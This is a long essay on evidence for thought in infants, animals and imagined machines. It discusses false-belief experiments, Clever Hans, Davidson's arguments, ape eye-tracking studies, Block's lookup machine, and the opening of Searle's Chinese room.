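*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a control devised by Atsushi Senju and colleagues. They let some 18-month-olds try on an opaque blindfold and others a transparent one that looked the same. Each infant then watched a puppet hide an object while an actor looked on. The actor put on the same kind of blindfold the infant had worn, and the puppet took the object away. Only infants who had worn the opaque kind expected her to act as if the object were still there. Both groups watched the same scene, so neither novelty nor a rule about how people outwardly behave can explain the difference. The infants seem to have used their own experience to work out whether the actor could see. However, they might still have followed the rule that people look where they last saw things, and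 the experiment used the same procedure that two laboratories failed to replicate.

*Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* tested whether distraction or memory interference could instead explain where infants look in these experiments. It found no connection between how prone infants were to these problems in a searching game and where they looked in a false-belief test. This counts against that explanation, but not against the idea that infants pick up an actor's interest.

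The best evidence against crediting infants with a full idea of belief comes from an experiment that replaced the actor. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports that 16-month-olds expected a newcomer to search for a toy as if she shared the first actor's belief, even though she had no information about where the toy had been. The infants may assume that everyone believes the same things, whereas four-year-olds understand that people's beliefs can differ.

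The home signers in Nicaragua give another reason for caution. These deaf adults have decades of social experience but have trouble predicting what a mistaken person will do, which is odd if infants of fifteen months can do it. The adults' picture test may have been harder. But they could judge what another person sees, and that ability doesn't seem to require a full language, whereas reasoning about false beliefs may. If infants' looks reflect only a sense of what others have seen, the infant and adult results don't conflict.

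Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that understanding belief develops in two steps. Infants and toddlers first learn to respond appropriately to a mistaken person they are interacting with. They can stand back and judge that the person's view misrepresents the world only when they reach preschool age. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, also describes a gradual progression, from understanding simple desires to understanding false beliefs. On the two-step view, a toddler's confusion about a cartoon bear matters less because the toddler was only watching the bear.

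### Actions in other settings

If Moll and colleagues are right, the most informative evidence should come from what infants do with other people. In earlier studies that Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) discuss, an adult struggled to open a box that no longer held her toy. Infants apparently thought she wanted the toy if she had not seen it being moved, and wanted the empty box open if she had. Knudsen and Liszkowski asked whether infants would act before an adult made such a mistake, and reported that 18-month-olds pointed to warn her. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location led to a different outcome.

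Looking, helping, warning and judging involve very different movements. Understanding what other people know might explain all four, whereas a habit of staring at unusual sights would not explain why an infant warns an adult. The evidence comes from different children in different laboratories, so it is weaker than if one group of infants had done all four. Researchers have had trouble repeating some of the helping studies too.

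### The argument from later speech

Parents usually assume that a baby has thoughts without waiting for experiments, because they know the baby is a young human being who will soon talk. Descartes gave much the same reason, which seemed to concern only what the baby would become.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a stronger argument from infants' later speech when he reviewed José Luis Bermúdez's *Thinking without Words* in the London Review of Books in 2003. Bermúdez believes that beings without a language cannot think about thoughts. Fodor replied that "our babies turn into us", so the difference between their minds and ours can't be that great. To learn English, a child has to learn that people use the words "it's raining" to communicate the thought that it is raining. Fodor asked how a child could learn this if its mind could not, even in principle, think about thoughts.

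In this version, later speech is evidence about the infant's present mind because something in the infant must explain how it comes to speak. But the explanation may require less than Fodor assumes. Sellars's child begins by saying "orange" for applause, and may start to think about other people's thoughts only after learning to talk with them. Rakoczy (2010), in *From Thought to Language to Thought*, doubts that such training could be enough, because a parrot can be trained to say words without ever learning to speak. He points out that at about one year infants begin to follow other people's gaze and to point things out to them, and that this behaviour reliably comes before language and predicts how it develops. If children who point more learn words sooner, it is more likely that they were already trying to communicate when they pointed.

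However, we can't determine when thought begins from the expectation of speech alone. Newborns and fifteen-month-olds are equally likely to talk one day, so this expectation gives no reason to credit only one group with thoughts. It also wrongly implies that a deaf infant who will never learn a language doesn't think. At fifteen months she may search for a hidden toy just as a hearing infant does, and whether she is thinking about the toy can't depend on whether a school for deaf children opens ten years later.

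Shared biology is similarly limited as evidence. Infants have human brains, which makes it more probable that they think, even before we test them. In *Neural signatures for sustaining object representations attributed to others*, 15 eight-month-olds saw an object disintegrate behind a barrier that hid it from an actor. The researchers reported that the infants' brains showed activity associated with keeping a hidden object in mind, as if on the actor's behalf. This activity is only a clue to what the infants were thinking, because the researchers had to infer from the scene what it represented. Human biology alone also doesn't guarantee an understanding of false belief, since the adult home signers had difficulty with it.

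Fodor also distinguishes between whether a being has thoughts and whether we can tell that it does. A three-month-old may have thoughts that no experiment can detect, just as strings may exist even if nobody can ever test string theory. This is a good reason not to conclude that younger infants who fail every test have no thoughts, but it gives us no reason to attribute any particular thought to them.

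### Between no thought and full thought

Some philosophers deny that infants think at all. Bar-On (2019) explains in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* that Donald Davidson held that nobody can believe something without knowing that beliefs may be false, and that only speakers who interpret one another can know this. Paul Grice took the opposite view that complex thoughts must come before language, because words get their meaning from speakers' intentions. Bar-On finds both views hard to accept as accounts of how language began, because Davidson leaves no intelligible path from creatures without thought to creatures with it, and Grice assumes that the mind already contained something very like language.

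Rakoczy also defends a position between the extremes. He thinks Davidson may be partly right, because children seem to need language to understand what a belief is. But that doesn't mean they need this understanding to have beliefs. If he is right, the disputed experiments with actors and boxes matter less than they seem to, since an infant with no idea of the actor's belief might still believe that the toy is in the green box.

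The evidence for such simpler beliefs is better. From about eight months, infants remove an obstacle to get at something, try another way if the first doesn't work, and show frustration when they fail. At 18 months, if an experimenter hides a toy in a small container and passes it through larger ones, infants search each in turn. Rakoczy takes this as a simple inference that if the toy isn't in this container, it must be in one of the others. But a habit of trying every container would produce the same behaviour, and the finding that children search faster as the alternatives run out comes from children several years older.

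Infants also adjust their behaviour to other people's reasons for acting. In a study by György Gergely and colleagues, infants early in their second year watched an adult switch on a light with her head. They later copied her and used their heads if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if hers had been full. Imitation alone cannot explain this difference, because the adult made the same unusual movement in both cases.

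Rakoczy argues that we should call such abilities thought because they are connected in the same way as Sellars's three kinds of move. Infants respond reliably to what they see, move from one state to another by something like inference, and act on the result. Nothing comparable happens when iron rusts in response to damp. But he admits that psychologists who describe infants' thinking as "proto-conceptual" mean little more than "somehow but not fully like the real thing". He expects thought without language to be less definite and narrower than a speaker's.

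Experiments can show somewhat more definitely what an infant thinks. When infants of about a year see one object go into a box, and then a different one come out and go back in, they keep searching if they find only one. This suggests they believe something else is in the box. They do this when the two objects are of different kinds, but not when objects of the same kind differ only in a property such as colour. So an infant who keeps searching seems to be looking for another kind of thing, and not just for something of another colour.

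## Dogs, a counting horse and chimpanzees

Infants later learn to talk, which gives us some reason to credit them with thoughts before they can express any. Because dogs never learn to talk, the case that they have thoughts depends much more on their behaviour.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the best-known example in 1972. In the version retold on the blog Notes from the Wired, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this. It rears up against the oak and barks excitedly into its branches. People watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak."

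There is no cat in the oak, so the dog can't be barking at one it sees there, and a false belief is the natural explanation. Malcolm thought the remark from the window was perfectly correct. But he distinguished thinking that the cat went up the oak from having the thought "The cat went up that oak", which he attributed only to beings with a language. The weaker claim is enough here, because it already credits the dog with a state that can be true or false.

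W. V. Quine wouldn't grant the dog even that much. According to Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, Quine held that when we say what a dog believes, we are using a "dramatic idiom", imagining ourselves in its place and speaking on its behalf. Bennett replies that many animals have beliefs and wants, and that saying so is a sober statement of fact.

### Davidson's case against the dog

Donald Davidson gave the most detailed argument against taking the remark literally, mainly in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982).

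He first points out that it is hard to say exactly what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, and could tell us so. Nothing the dog does seems to show which description fits its belief.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a gap in this argument. Even if beliefs and sentences both have precise content, it doesn't follow that a believer needs sentences, because something else might also have precise content. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. We can rule out some descriptions by watching the dog on other days. If it behaves the same way at young trees, the oak's age doesn't affect its behaviour. We might never choose between "tree" and "tall thing that cats climb", but this leaves us unsure how the dog thinks of the oak, not whether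 it thinks the cat is up there.

Davidson then argues that nobody can have one belief by itself. To believe something about a tree, one needs many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have leaves, although he gives no fixed list. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, gives two examples that show the appeal of this idea. If a child could reliably pick out rabbits but refused to call them animals, we would have good reason to deny that the child knew what a rabbit was. A mouse looking at a table knows nothing of meals or furniture, so it is hard to say that it sees the thing as a table.

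But the dog may well have some of the related beliefs. It may expect cats to climb, branches to hold them, and a cat that has gone up a tree to still be there if it hasn't come down. An observer could test each of these separately. The dog will never know that roots take up water, but many four-year-olds don't know that either. Since Davidson doesn't say how many related beliefs are enough, this step shows at most that a dog's idea of a tree involves far fewer beliefs than ours.

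His main argument is about the concept of belief, and it has three premises:

1. A being that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A being that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A being that has the concept of belief has a language.

For the second premise, Davidson argues that a belief can be mistaken, and that nobody can hold one without understanding that it might be. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false. For the third premise, he relies on what he calls triangulation, in which two beings respond to the same object and to each other. He thinks we get the idea of objective truth only by comparing our view of the object with somebody else's, and that we need language to do so.

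Roskies tests these premises by asking what "the concept of belief" means. If it means the understanding that children show when they pass the spoken false-belief test, the second premise is false, because two-year-olds who can't pass the test say things like "I want the green monkey!" and hardly anyone doubts that they have wants and beliefs. If the infant looking studies are right, children understand false belief before they can talk, and the third premise is false instead. Her argument works whichever way the dispute about infants turns out. The Nicaraguan home signers pose the same problem for Davidson, because they failed false-belief tests as adults but plainly had beliefs.

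Davidson probably meant something less demanding, that a believer must grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies replies that even infants can be surprised. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen one after the other, and looked longer if only one was there when the screen came down. This reply is weaker, because the infants might have detected a mismatch without recognising that they had been wrong. A thermostat also responds to a mismatch, between the set and actual temperatures. Couto (2022) notes that Davidson later stopped relying on surprise.

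Roskies has a better objection to triangulation. Two beings could compare their responses to an object by acting on it together, so it is unclear why they would need to speak. And before I can compare my view with yours, I must already think of you as part of a world outside my mind, but triangulation was supposed to be how I got the idea of such a world.

Couto thinks Davidson was a sceptic about animal thought and never meant to deny it outright. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson admitted that his was "a proposal we need not accept". On this reading, saying that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak helps us predict what the dog will do, but we can never confirm that it is literally true. Couto also discusses young vervet monkeys, which sometimes give the wrong alarm call and seem to improve after older monkeys correct them. Davidson thought that correcting behaviour doesn't by itself teach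 anyone that the behaviour was incorrect, and he compared toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

Davidson is right that an animal can improve without knowing that it made a mistake. But Couto's conclusion seems to require us to rule out every other explanation before we can believe that an animal has thoughts, and we don't require this for anything else we can't observe directly. An experimenter can test whether a particular alternative explains the behaviour. The most famous experiment of this kind involved a horse.

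### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Hans that appeared to add, work with fractions, read German and give the date. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. Von Osten had spent years teaching him and charged no admission. In 1904 a commission that included a circus owner and the director of the Berlin zoo found no sign of trickery. Hans answered strangers even when von Osten was away.

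Oskar Pfungst, a student of the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then investigated how Hans did it, and published his results in a 1907 book. He began by varying what the questioner knew. Somebody held up a numbered card, and Hans had to tap out the number. Hans was right 98 per cent of the time when the questioner had seen the card, and 8 per cent of the time when the questioner hadn't. In another test, von Osten whispered one number to Hans, Pfungst whispered a second, and Hans had to add them. He gave the right total in 3 of 31 trials when neither man knew the other's number, and in 29 of 31 when someone present knew both.

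So Hans depended on somebody nearby knowing the answer. To find out how the answer reached him, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand to one side. Hans strained to see round the blinders and sometimes managed it. He answered correctly in 89 per cent of the trials when he could see the questioner and in about 6 per cent when he could not.

Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed and their heads rose, often by less than a millimetre, and he stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by making the same movements on purpose, without asking a question. He later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while visitors concentrated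 on a number. Most of them gave him the same signal without knowing it.

After these tests, Hans's correct answers are almost no evidence that he could calculate. Before the tests, it was hard to see how else a horse could get so many sums right. But a horse that only watched people's heads would succeed and fail in exactly the same trials as Hans. A bad mood or a dislike of the blinders can't explain his failures, because he did well with the blinders on whenever he could see past them.

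Hans may still have had thoughts, though probably not about fractions. He had noticed a movement that scientists and horse trainers had overlooked, and he may have believed that stopping when he saw it would get him a piece of carrot. Pfungst didn't test whether Hans believed this or had only formed a habit.

### Morgan's canon

People often cite Hans in support of Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it equally well. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published the rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), ten years before the horse became famous.

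Morgan's dog, Tony, shows why Morgan wanted such a rule. Tony could open the garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to look out through the railings at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch with his head and the gate swung open. He needed many more attempts before he could do it smoothly. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might well have concluded that Tony understood how latches work. In a later edition, Morgan added that his rule does not exclude explaining behaviour by a higher ability if we already have independent evidence that the animal has that ability.

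It isn't always obvious which ability is lower. Hans had to notice movements that most people can't see, and this seems lower than adding two and three only because we are familiar with schools. Pfungst didn't need to rank the two abilities to find out which explanation was right, because the explanations predicted different results when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Bennett recommends the same approach in place of an economy rule, and relies on ordinary simplicity only when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Suppose an animal can match groups of up to three things but does nothing that involves larger numbers. We could say that it has no concept of four, or that it has the concept but something stops it using the concept except in some special task it would perform equally well on either explanation. Bennett prefers the first explanation because the second adds both a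 concept and an obstacle, and neither is needed to explain the animal's behaviour. The second would become reasonable if we later found that our best account of how the animal grasps three implied that it also grasps four, and that the animal had other obstacles of the same kind.

In practice Bennett can be as strict as Morgan. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney recorded one vervet monkey's alarm calls and played them through a hidden loudspeaker when there was no danger. After a few false alarms, the other monkeys stopped responding to that kind of call from that monkey. Bennett thinks they were following a principle that guides almost every animal, "If it doesn't work, drop it", rather than deciding that the caller was a liar.

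Bennett also warns against assuming that an animal is thinking about the past just because the past explains its behaviour. A dog might hide from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. The kick explains why the dog takes this man to be dangerous, but the dog need not be thinking about yesterday. Bennett suspects that only language could show that a being has thoughts about the past, or general thoughts such as "all men of that sort are dangerous". The deaf boy who refused medicine because he had seen patients die is at least a difficulty for this view, although he had gestures and explained himself only later, in writing.

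### Does the chimpanzee know what you think?

David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in a 1978 paper, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, whether an ape understands that others want and believe things. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah short films of a man trying to solve a problem, such as reaching bananas that hung too high. They stopped each film before he solved it and gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, so nobody could cue her as von Osten had cued Hans, and she rang a bell when she had finished. In the first series she chose the solution 21 times out of 24.

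Premack and Woodruff concluded that Sarah knew what the man wanted. Bennett objects that she may only have known what he would do. Someone can expect a man to tie a broken rope together without thinking about his mind, just as we can expect water to run downhill. Bennett would accept that an animal has thoughts about another's thoughts only if it made so many different predictions that the simplest explanation for them all was that it had a few beliefs about what the other thinks and wants. Sarah's choices were too few and too similar to meet this standard.

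Several philosophers who commented on the paper, including Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, suggested a better test. Harman proposed moving a banana from one pot to another while a chimpanzee is distracted, then checking whether a second chimpanzee that saw everything expects the first to reach into the original pot. Developmental psychologists turned this proposal into the false-belief test for children, and decades passed before researchers brought it back to apes. In the earlier attempts, the apes had to choose a container or compete for food, and they generally failed.

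Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues instead tracked the eyes of about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). In one film, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then leaves. The man comes back and walks towards the haystacks with his stick raised. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. In a second film, with a stone hidden in one of two boxes, 17 out of 22 looked first at the box where the man should have believed the stone was.

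If the apes had looked at random, a result at least as good as the first would occur about once in 20 experiments, and one at least as good as the second less than once in 100. The films also rule out some simple explanations. The figure or the stone was gone by the time the man returned, so the apes were not looking at where it really was. In some versions the man saw it only in its first hiding place, and in others he also saw it move to the second before he left. An ape that always looked at the first place, or always at the second, would have been right only half the time.

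The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might have been responding to colours and movements in the films. Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the actors with moving shapes, and the apes no longer looked ahead to the correct place. But the apes might still have been following a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues gave each ape experience of one of two barriers, which looked the same from a distance but were opaque or see-through up close. The apes then watched a man stand behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to expect him to search where the object had been. Like the infants in the blindfold experiment, the apes seem to have used their own experience to judge what he could see, but they might still have used that rule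 to predict where he would search.

The follow-up studies with apes came largely from the same group of researchers. Another team reported in 2020 that Japanese macaques also look ahead in this way, and stop when researchers temporarily silence part of the frontal cortex. That supports the original finding, but it is odd that monkeys pass this test when they fail most others of its kind. The method is also based on Victoria Southgate's experiment with two-year-olds, which two laboratories could not reproduce.

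In a 2025 study by Luke Townrow and Krupenye, three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. They were apparently keeping track of what he didn't know, though this doesn't show that they understood false belief. Apes probably represent something about what others have seen, but it is much less certain that they have the concept of a belief.

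### Crows, parrots and the relation of sameness

Davidson's argument was about one concept, but Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, asks how a being without language could show that it has any concept at all. Followers of Sellars would not accept that a parrot taught to say "red" in front of red things has the concept of red, because the parrot can't conclude that the thing isn't green.

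Nelson starts from Sellars's idea that an animal finds its way about by building something like an inner map. A map can show particular things and their features. A large dot can stand for a large city, and the distance between two dots for the distance between two cities. Two things are the same in some respect, such as colour or size, so thinking of them as the same means comparing features the map already shows, not adding another item to it. Nelson concludes that an animal has concepts if it can solve a task only by grasping sameness or difference.

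He applies this to experiments in which Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2021) tested crows and amazon parrots. The birds first learned to match a sample card with one of two others by colour, shape or number of items. They were then right 79 per cent of the time with new cards, and 82 per cent when the cards matched only by size, which they hadn't been trained on. Nelson doesn't count this as evidence of concepts, because if the sample shows something large, the bird need only look for another large thing, and a map could guide it.

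In the next task, the sample might show a cross and a square, while one choice card shows a triangle and a circle and the other shows two triangles. Neither card shares a shape with the sample, but the triangle and circle are the correct match because they differ from each other, as the cross and square do. The birds had never been trained to match in this way, yet they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. In the same sessions they got 75 per cent right on the ordinary matching task.

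A deflationary explanation is that the birds judged how alike the two items on each card looked overall. One of Nelson's examples shows how to test this. The sample has a red circle and a yellow circle. One card has a green square and a green cross, and the other has a green square and a blue cross. The green and blue card is correct because its colours differ, as the sample's do. But the sample's items differ in only one respect, as do the two green items, whereas the items on the correct card differ in both colour and shape. A bird that went by overall likeness would therefore choose the wrong card.

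The birds might instead have matched the number of colours on each card, since they had already learned to match by number. Nelson could answer with a point he takes from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pack of cards and asks "How many?", you have to know whether to count cards, suits or packs. Counting colours likewise requires treating two patches as the same colour. This answer would be convincing if the birds counted, but less so if a card with one colour simply looked different to them from a card with two.

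The main objection from within Sellars's philosophy is that having a concept also requires knowledge. On his account, someone who knows that a tie is green must also know that their own judgements of colour are reliable, which seems beyond a crow. Nelson replies that it is enough to distinguish in practice between how things are and how they look, and he cites work with chimpanzees by Carla Krachun and colleagues (2016), who put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind one that made it look large. The chimpanzees had seen what the lenses did, and they chose the grape that was really larger, even after the experimenter had moved the containers out of sight. They also chose the magnifying lens when it had a large grape behind it and the alternative was a medium grape behind plain glass, so they had not merely learned to avoid that lens.

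All the chimpanzees passed the tests with lenses. Half passed a similar test with a mirror that changed the apparent number of treats, and five out of seven passed one with coloured filters. These results are also evidence against Davidson, who thought that only language users could grasp that things may not be as they seem. They support Nelson's argument, but not as much as he needs, because the birds that matched relations have not taken the lens test. Chimpanzees have passed both kinds of test, but the ones Nelson says succeeded at relational matching had been trained to use symbols. The birds' results are good evidence that they can compare relations. Whether this amounts to having concepts depends on how much of Sellars's theory one accepts.

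### Removing the cue

Pfungst removed the cue he suspected and checked whether the behaviour he wanted to explain continued. Bennett applied the same reasoning to cockerels that Peter Marler's team was studying at Rockefeller University. When a cockerel sees what looks like a predator, it is most likely to give an alarm call if there is a hen in the next cage, and it almost never calls if the cage is empty. It seems to call to warn her. Bennett asked Marler whether the cockerel could see into the next cage, and Marler said that it could. The call might then be a fixed response to seeing a predator and a hen together. Bennett wanted to know what the bird would do with only indirect evidence that a hen was there, and whether it could learn to treat new things as evidence of her presence.

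The experimenter must remove the cue without also removing the information that a thinking animal would need. If Pfungst's blinders had hidden the numbers as well as the questioner, even a horse that could add would have failed. If the behaviour continues without the cue, this is evidence only against explanations that depend on that cue. The apes' pattern of looking stayed the same when the hidden figure left the scene, but they could still have been using the rule about where people last saw things.

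Malcolm only told a story about his dog, but one could test it in the same way. The dog may bark at the oak out of habit, because its chases usually end there. If so, it should bark at the oak even when it has seen the cat swerve into the maple. Or it may go to whichever tree smells more strongly of cat, which someone could test by rubbing a cat's blanket on the maple beforehand. If the dog went to the maple when it had seen the swerve and to the oak when it hadn't, regardless of which tree smelled more strongly of cat, neither habit nor scent would explain why it barked at the wrong tree.

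## Imagined machines used against behaviourism and functionalism

Oskar Pfungst could find out what Clever Hans was doing because the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner. Philosophers have imagined beings that would defeat any such experiment. Some hide what they think or feel in every situation, and others always behave like a thinking person without thinking. Nobody expects to meet such a being, but a definition of thought has to be right about every possible being, so an imaginary one can refute it even if it is little help in judging whether a real animal thinks.

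The behaviourist criterion, which equates a thought with dispositions to behave, fails if a being could have either without the other.

### People who never show pain

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued that a being could have pain without any of the usual dispositions to behave in certain ways. He compared pain to polio, which doctors once recognised by its symptoms. After they traced it to a virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. In Putnam's view, "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, not the symptoms. He thought "pain" works in a similar way. Pain is what normally makes people wince and cry out, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

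He then imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and bead of sweat because they think it important not to show pain. They feel pain as we do and dislike it as much. They sometimes admit, in a pleasant voice, that they are in agony.

A behaviourist could point out that the super-spartans still report their pain, and that their children presumably cry before they learn not to. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the adults' beliefs about pain. Finally, he imagines the "super-super-spartans" of the X-world, who refuse even to talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think, "If it goes on one minute longer I shall scream", but never scream.

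The behaviourist might reply that the X-worlder still has a disposition to scream if he stops caring about his family's honour. But this condition mentions what he cares about, which is another state of mind. The same problem arose with the woman who puts on a scarf only if she wants to stay warm. Putnam concludes that the statement that someone is in pain implies nothing by itself about what the person will do, or even what they will probably do.

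The example applies to thought as well as to experiences such as pain. The X-worlder believes that he is in pain and that screaming would disgrace his family, but his behaviour shows neither belief. He presumably shows many other beliefs when he talks about his work or the weather, so we can't infer that a being could hide all its thoughts. But we can't define a particular belief by the behaviour that usually goes with it.

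Some behaviourists would object that nobody could ever test whether X-worlders feel pain, so the story is meaningless. Putnam answers that we can test more than behaviour. Suppose scientists discovered waves coming from human brains and found a fairly simple way to decode them into English sentences that matched what people said they were thinking. If the same method turned an X-worlder's waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance could hardly explain it. We could still be wrong, and Putnam imagines a second kind of wave that decodes into the X-worlders' laughter at having fooled us with the first. But he argues that scientists only have to rule out reasonable alternatives, not every conceivable one.

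### A machine that looks up every reply

It is harder to find a case of the right behaviour without the thought. In a later paper, Ned Block notes that the same movements can have different mental causes, since they might be a throw or a dance to get ants off. But the thrower and the dancer would behave differently if somebody took the ants away, so a behaviourist can distinguish them by their dispositions. To refute the behaviourist, one needs a being that does not think but would behave like a thinker whatever happened.

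A person can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), therefore treats intelligence as the behaviourist's strongest case. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Before attacking the behaviourist's definition, he improves it by defining conversational intelligence as the *capacity* to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. Paralysed people and people who play dumb still have this capacity, so they are no longer counterexamples.

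Block then describes a machine that has the capacity but no intelligence. The number of different series of sentences that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because the language has a limited number of words and people can type only so fast. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might answer everything as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They store the results on tape.

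The machine only searches stored conversations. When you type a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When you answer, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can continue sensibly for an hour, whatever you say.

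If Block is right, two beings could have the same capacity for conversation even though only one of them can think. The difference would have to lie in how they produce their replies. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

Block disagrees with the objection that all machines owe their intelligence to their programmers. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he would say its intelligence was its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents had contributed. But when the lookup machine makes a joke, someone on the team thought of it in advance as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man who impresses everyone by playing two chess grandmasters at once, but only copies each grandmaster's moves against the other.

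Block says the machine is unintelligent because it does only the simplest processing of information, not because of its history. It would be just as unintelligent, he says, if its tapes had come together by a cosmic accident. He admits that he cannot say exactly how much richer the processing must be, but thinks one can recognise a clear case of too little, just as one can tell without a full theory of life that a paper clip is not alive.

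Block excludes one kind of inner process, but he does not require a thinker to work as we do or in any other particular way. In his example, we trade with Martians, read their journals and enjoy their films, and then learn that their minds solve problems by quite different methods from ours. He argues that it would be chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the machine is no counterexample to behaviourism, because a behaviourist could tell it from a thinker. A behaviourist might look for the difference in remarks about the present, since the programmers could not have written a sensible opinion on this morning's news. Block anticipates this and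 answers that an intelligent castaway would have no such opinion either.

A castaway could still remark on the rain outside his hut, which a machine that handles only typed sentences couldn't do. But Block extends the idea to a robot. If its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of possible series of them in an hour. The programmers could store a suitable movement for each series, including those in which it starts to rain. The robot would then respond to its surroundings as well as we do, but it would still look up every response.

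### How long the list would be

Nobody could build the machine. Take a conversation of 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, which gives

10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰⁰

strings of words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store a whole conversation, we would need 10³⁹²⁰ universes.

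Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but leaving them out still leaves too many. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰¹. Block's own estimate is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, which assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences per conversation.

A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each remark, so the list branches only when the human speaks. If the human contributes half of the 1,000 words and may type anything, there are still 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of human words. If storing each sequence took one atom, the universe would run out of atoms by the human's 20th word, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of that length.

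Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible. Behaviourists meant to define the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. He adds that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head, but his reply doesn't depend on this speculation. If someone defined a genuine banknote as anything that looks exactly like one, the logical possibility of a perfect forgery would refute the definition, even if no forger could make one.

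The numbers matter much more if we treat behaviour as evidence. A shopkeeper can reasonably trust the look of a banknote if perfect forgeries are impossible and poor ones are easy to spot. Similarly, conversation is evidence of thought to the extent that it would be improbable without thought. A lookup machine of the full size cannot exist, so it doesn't make conversation without thought any more probable. After a long conversation about unfamiliar things, we can be sure we haven't been talking to one.

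But other machines without thought might produce the same conversation with far less storage. Block points out that his machine is better than it needs to be, since people misread sentences, lose interest and complain about the test. A machine that only had to match people might manage with a small number of stored conversations and a collection of tricks. So behaviour is evidence against complete lookup, because the universe is too small to hold the full table, but it is not evidence against every unthinking mechanism.

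Daniel Dennett suggested instead redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive growth in the amount of searching required. Block thinks this gives up behaviourism, because it places a condition on what happens inside. He also thinks it may exclude us, since our minds may only postpone the explosion for as long as we need to. These are fair objections to a definition, but anyone who uses behaviour only as evidence can accept Dennett's point. A long conversation is informative because some ways of producing it would take too much room.

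### The Chinese room

The lookup machine does not refute the functionalist criterion, which identifies a thought by its causal role. The machine's only state is its place on a tape, so it has no states that could combine the way a belief about the cold combines with a wish for warmth.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) attacked a more specific claim, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Functionalists have reason to find this claim attractive, because a program specifies how a system's states lead to one another and can run on many kinds of hardware. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale. Given a story about a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, although the story didn't say so.

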